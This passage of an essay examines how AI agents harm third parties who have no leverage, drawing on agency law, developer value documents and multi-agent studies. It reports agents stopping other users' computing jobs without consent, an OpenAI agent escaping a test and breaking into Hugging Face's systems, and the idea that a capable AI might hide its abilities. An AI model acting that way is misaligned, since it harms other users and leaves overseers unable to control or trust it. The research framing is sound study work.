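Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if an AI could get all it wanted without touching what they have. He doubts this would last, because an AI could take people's resources without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy. The main disagreement is therefore about how much an AI would want, and historical cases can't settle it.

### Where the comparison with organizations fails

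Most of the best-known cases became known because something went badly wrong. Nobody studies a valley that a utility considered flooding and then left alone, so we don't know how often powerful organizations spare people who have no leverage. The choice of cases can also favor good behavior. Kaufmann and Pape, for example, chose Britain's campaign against the slave trade because it was unusually costly.

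Studies that don't start from a disaster find smaller effects. Pollution typically rose by less than 10% after Brazilian counties split and after American parent companies gained protection from cleanup costs. Losing leverage made things worse in both cases, but not catastrophically.

But these results are not very reassuring about AI, because the people affected lost only one kind of leverage. Brazilians downstream could still vote in state and national elections, and the American plants still had to obey pollution laws. Kulveit and colleagues note that we have never seen societies function without needing people. We would have to extrapolate far beyond these cases to forecast what would happen if people lost every kind of leverage at once, and the damage could grow much faster than the losses of leverage seen so far suggest.

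The organizations in the record also had people inside them who could object. Peter Buxtun left the Public Health Service and took the Tuskegee study to the press. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Byrnes adds, in his exchange with Barnett, that the people who make decisions at even a ruthless company want to breathe clean air themselves. An organization run by AI could lack all of these checks, so in this respect the historical record may make the future look too safe.

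These checks were often weak, though. The Tuskegee study lasted for 40 years, and one DuPont employee kept quiet because his family needed his paycheck. An AI has no family to support, and if its developers trained it to refuse orders to harm people, it might do so more reliably than a frightened employee. But it might never refuse if they trained it only to obey.

The biggest difference from the historical cases is that people can use training to influence what an AI cares about, whereas villagers had no such influence over a dam's engineers. Conitzer acknowledges in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that the comparison with ants fails on this point, because we create AI and ants did not create us. People can still delay or stop the development of more capable AI, so they have leverage now that they might lose later. Mohseni argues that they should use it to secure commitments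 while they can. He warns against halting an AI merely because it is capable, since a capable AI would then have a reason to hide its abilities even if it meant no harm.

Only a few people train AI systems, and they may not give much weight to everyone else. Even if they did, and the AI followed its instructions faithfully, the instructions might not be good enough. Conitzer illustrates this by imagining humans whom ants have trained to serve them. In one version, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another version, the ants allow only actions they can understand. When a fungus strikes, the humans may lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

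## Designing AI agents to protect third parties

AI can harm people who have no leverage over it even if it is not stronger than humans. Companies already use AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as placing orders or changing bookings instead of only writing text. An agent acts on behalf of a *principal*, which can be a person or an organization. It can also affect *third parties*, who are neither the agent nor its principal and may never learn that an agent was involved.

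Suppose a hospital chain's AI purchasing agent orders 20,000 uniforms from a factory with 300 workers. Each uniform takes two hours to make, so the order needs 40,000 hours of work, or about 44 hours a week for each worker over three weeks. But the hospital chain would save $3,000 in rental fees if the uniforms came a week sooner, so the agent asks for delivery in two weeks and the factory's manager agrees. Each worker now has to work about 67 hours a week. The agent has followed its instructions, which didn't mention the workers, and saved the hospital chain money.

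### Who counts as a third party in law

Computer scientists usually model two parties, an agent and whoever gives it a goal. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also covers the third party the agent deals with. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that developers have neglected this third party, as well as the agent's duty of loyalty to whoever it acts for.

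Loyalty means that everything the agent gains from the job belongs to the principal. A human agent who has $10,000 to buy some goods and finds them for $9,000 can't keep the difference. Other rules protect the seller. If the agent says whom it represents and has authority to buy, the contract is between the seller and the principal. If it hides that it has a principal, the seller can sue the agent for payment. An agent that exceeds its authority is also liable for the seller's losses. An AI agent has no money to lose, so Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they work for.

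These rules would help the factory's owner, who would know who was buying the uniforms and whom to sue for payment, but they would do little for the workers, who are not parties to the sale. The third party in agency law can normally refuse to deal, which is a form of leverage. The workers would be a fourth party, and their protection has to come from elsewhere, such as labor law or a union.

### What public documents about agents leave out

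*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One person coded whether each document described certain features clearly, partly or not at all.

| Feature | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
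| A record of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check placed before a consequential step | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge what the agent did | 1 |

Of the 30 documents that clearly described effects on third parties, at most one also clearly described a way to challenge them. The only document that clearly described such a way was about designing AI that people can contest in general, and did not describe a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo found that documents rarely provided for telling third parties what had happened or giving them standing to object. For example, if an agent cancels a traveler's seat on someone else's instructions, the traveler may have no way to find out which company to ask.

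The sample was not random, and nobody repeated the coding. Researchers also have little reason to describe complaint procedures in their papers, and a company may have one that it mentions only in its terms of service. The count is therefore evidence that outsiders would struggle to find a way to complain, and weaker evidence that none exists, though the difference may not matter much to a factory worker on another continent.

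### What developers tell their models about outsiders

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values that the AI developer Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Claude takes instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users of those products. The January 2026 text tells Claude to treat instructions from anyone else as information, not as orders, while still showing those people decency and care. It also says that a good professional does not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, so Claude would have to notice for itself when an instruction could harm a third party.

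OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Spec now has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care, another of the values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

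Under both documents, models should therefore consider outsiders, but neither description specifies how much a principal should give up for them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The uniform order is a difficult case because it may be legal where the factory is, and the factory's manager, not the agent, sets the workers' hours.

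These documents are also statements of intent. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always live up to its constitution, so tests are better evidence of what models do.

### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

The closest test so far is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which put AI agents in charge of something several people had to share. It ran 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups sharing a food order or a booking. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

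The table gives results for two Claude models. In the clinic, success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for whoever was moved to make room.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
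| Clinic (share of successes) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the shared orders and bookings, a single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. Some of those requests were about safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

The single agent probably did better mainly because it saw everyone's requests together, which says little about how much it cared. The agents' treatment of people they did *not* serve is more revealing. With the computing budget, the OpenAI and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. (Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's.)

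Runs with these takeovers usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a cost-benefit test would usually favor them.

Opus 5's agents showed restraint elsewhere, but in 72% of runs they made at least one change to the shared orders and bookings that went against another user's request, about as often as the other models' agents did.

The people in these tests had agents to speak for them, except for the clinic's routine patients, whose appointments could be moved to make room. The results therefore probably understate the problem for people who have no agent. Research on bargaining has the same limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate prices as buyers and sellers, and people with weaker models tended to get worse deals. But a seller with a weak agent can still refuse a bad price, while the factory's workers have no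 part in the negotiation.

### Counting the people affected before acting

Before it places an order, the agent could ask the factory how many workers it has and how long a uniform takes to make, then work out how many hours a week the workers would have to work. This serves the same purpose as the survey a dam builder should carry out, but it takes almost no time, while surveying a valley can take months.

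There is some evidence that making agents read their messages before acting would help. In the shared orders and bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47–67% of runs. Agents honored the request 56–68% of the time when they had received it in time, compared with 19–36% when they had not. The researchers then repeated failed runs with software that blocked an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these runs and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated without the block.

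Lack of information therefore explains much of the harm in that setting, but not all of it. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, the acting Opus 5 agent had every relevant fact for 57% of the urgent patients it failed to book.

The purchasing agent would also find it harder to get good information. It receives no messages from the workers, so it has to rely on the factory's manager, who may overstate the size of his workforce to win the order. If a second hospital chain's agent places an identical order for the same three weeks, each agent will calculate a 44-hour week, but the workers will have to work 89 hours. To catch this, the agents would need to see the factory's whole order book, which the factory may not want to show its customers.

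### Making one party responsible

A large purchase might involve several agents, one to find suppliers, another to negotiate and another to check the contract. Each could do its job well without considering the suppliers' workers.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases.

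Either a single agent did the work or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model. The single agent usually put the patients first. Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 5 points or less with two of the weaker models.

The table shows how many more cases other arrangements caught than an ordinary team did, averaged over the models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of the difference came from agents testing the finished program, noticing that it would harm patients and trying to fix it.

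| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 84% |
| A team with a group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| A team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| A team with one agent as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| A team with both a document and a lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's work. Telling all eight agents that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other. A safety lead alone worked unevenly on two of the five models, so combining the lead with a document was the most dependable approach.

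This is better evidence for having a single responsible party than the record of dams, because the researchers compared teams that were identical except for whether they had a lead. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers did not assign the testing and fixing at random. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The evidence is also limited to five models, all from Anthropic.

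A lead also needs to know what to protect. With the shared computing budget, a lead told to get the most value for the group improved results at every team size, but letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference with the shared orders and bookings.

The sepsis program's instructions mentioned patients, but a hospital's instructions for buying uniforms would probably not mention factory workers, so a safety lead might check only that the uniforms were fireproof. An AI lead also loses nothing if it fails, so somebody at the hospital chain would have to be responsible for it, with a job or a budget at risk.

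### Letting outsiders refuse

Many agents already ask the user for approval before an important step, but a hospital manager who approves the order consents only for the hospital, not for the workers. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that access to a shared calendar does not give an agent the authority to cancel someone else's meeting. They also warn that people who have to approve too many steps stop reading what they approve.

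An agent that places hundreds of orders a day could not wait for workers to vote on each one, but the workers could set terms for refusal in advance. Their union might agree with the factory's customers on a limit of 48 working hours a week, and the purchasing software would then reject any order that required more. For example, it would reject a two-week deadline if the factory needed three weeks to fill the order within that limit.

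I know of no need to ask whether such a limit is technically difficult, since the software only has to compare two numbers.

The limit might not hold. The villagers of Niyamgiri could block a mine because the ore was under their hills, but a purchasing agent needs only seconds to move an order to a factory without a union. The workers would then avoid the long hours but lose the work. A limit would protect them better if it applied to everything the hospital chain bought, from any factory.

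A veto can also block changes that would do more good than harm, as the takeovers of computing jobs suggest. That drawback seems acceptable when the people affected could lose a lot and the principal could lose $3,000.

### Tracing an action to someone who can pay

Someone harmed by an agent may not be able to tell whose it is. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected.

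*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an AI agent's owner. An authority such as the police plants distinctive text, perhaps an invented reference number, in something the agent is about to read. It then asks the company that hosts the agent's model to search its logs for that text and identify the account. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. If the owner rewrites incoming text, the authority instead uses signals that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. The method does not cover models that owners run on their own computers, and the agent must still be active when the authority starts looking.

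*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more ambitious approach, a new kind of company that AIs run and identifiable people own. Each of the company's official actions would need a digital certificate, so victims could trace the action to the company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues also expect AIs to avoid causing harm if paying damages would use up resources they need for their own goals. This is untested, and owners might keep such companies too poor to pay. American plants polluted more after a court ruling protected their parent companies from cleanup costs.

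The uniform order already names the hospital chain as the buyer, so the workers' problem is proving that the chain should pay for what the factory did. The agent's log would be strong evidence if it showed that the agent calculated a 67-hour week and placed the order anyway. But this gives the hospital chain a reason to stop its agent from doing the calculation, much as DuPont put off studying its chemical until somebody sued. Courts would therefore need to penalize buyers for failing to calculate working hours as well as for ignoring the result.

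### Giving complaints some force

To complain, the workers would need to know that an agent had placed the order and whom to contact. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each important action an identifier, naming who reviews challenges to it, and keeping the evidence long enough for people to come forward. The factory could post the order's number and a contact address on its wall. The workers would see only the part of the record that concerned them, which would protect other people's privacy.

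No study has tested whether such a route gets results for outsiders. The record of development banks is discouraging, since most complaints led to no recorded promise. Speed would be a bigger problem here because the order takes two weeks. An office that takes months to reply could offer the workers money but could not spare them the overtime. The office would need the power to extend the deadline while it investigated.

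The company that supplies the model could provide that power, because it can restrict or suspend a customer's account. A lender has similar leverage over a dam builder, but the model supplier has the advantage that a customer still needs the model after any one order is finished. But the hospital chain could switch to another supplier, and a company that earns fees from it has little reason to side with the workers.

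### Training agents to care about outsiders

Developers can also try to make agents give outsiders' interests some weight without outside pressure. In the uniform order, a small weight would be enough for the agent to choose the later date. If two weeks of extreme overtime does $100 of harm to each worker, the total harm is $30,000, and the agent would need to give it just over a tenth of the weight it gave the hospital chain's money. The much higher weights in Mohseni's model are for an AI that would have to give up far more.

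The computing-budget test offers some evidence that models differ in this respect. All the models faced the same scenarios with the same tools, so different incentives or information cannot easily explain why some took over other users' jobs several times per run and Opus 5 never did. Opus 5 may just be more cautious, though, and its behavior with the shared orders suggests that its restraint depends on the situation. The situation also mattered in the sepsis results, where models that protected patients when working alone often failed to do so in a team.

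Specific instructions may be more reliable than general concern. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both results were better than those of a single agent serving everyone. A purchasing agent might likewise do better with a rule about working hours than with a general request to be considerate. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and general concern is meant for cases nobody anticipated.

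A developer can train a model more thoroughly than any government could train its dam engineers, and a developer that does this well can protect people affected by millions of orders. A mistake would spread just as widely. One hospital's buyer may consider factory workers whom another hospital's buyer overlooks, but a model that overlooks them will do so for every customer that uses it.

### Whether users would be worse off

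An agent that weighs everyone's interests may serve its user badly. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent buys from the one charging more because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favors. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai conclude that AI agents should be loyal to their principals except where this would break the law. Under that rule, the hospital chain's agent would order two-week delivery wherever a 67-hour week was legal.

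The agent could take the workers into account and stay loyal to the hospital chain by telling it that the earlier date would probably mean 67-hour weeks and that waiting would cost $3,000, then letting a manager decide. The manager could not later claim not to have known. This protects the workers only if the manager cares about them or fears bad publicity, but it is much better than secretly choosing the later date. The agent might be wrong about the factory, which could be planning to hire 150 temporary workers and keep everyone at 44 hours. Some workers might also want the overtime pay, and nobody can correct the agent on either point if it keeps its reasons to itself.

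Competition also makes this difficult. If one developer's agents protect strangers at a cost to users of a few thousand dollars an order, some users will switch to agents that don't. A law requiring all purchasing agents to protect strangers would remove that reason to switch, at least within one country.

### Who decides whose interests count

Training agents to care about outsiders also gives developers a good deal of power. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes its Spec and sets the limits within which businesses and users can direct its models. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. The factory's workers have no vote in either company and depend on the companies' staff to think of them, as villagers depended on dam builders to decide who counted as affected.

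A developer that trains an agent only to save its user money has chosen to give the workers' hours no weight. The phonograph buyer might reasonably ask why a software company's views on animals should raise the price, but the company would also be making a choice if it left such concerns out.

Developers could reduce their own discretion by taking limits from labor laws and union agreements, which workers or their representatives may have helped to write. If workers had won a 48-hour week, for example, the agent would enforce it regardless of the developer's views on overtime. This approach would protect workers least in countries where they cannot vote or organize. The developer's judgment might be their only protection there.
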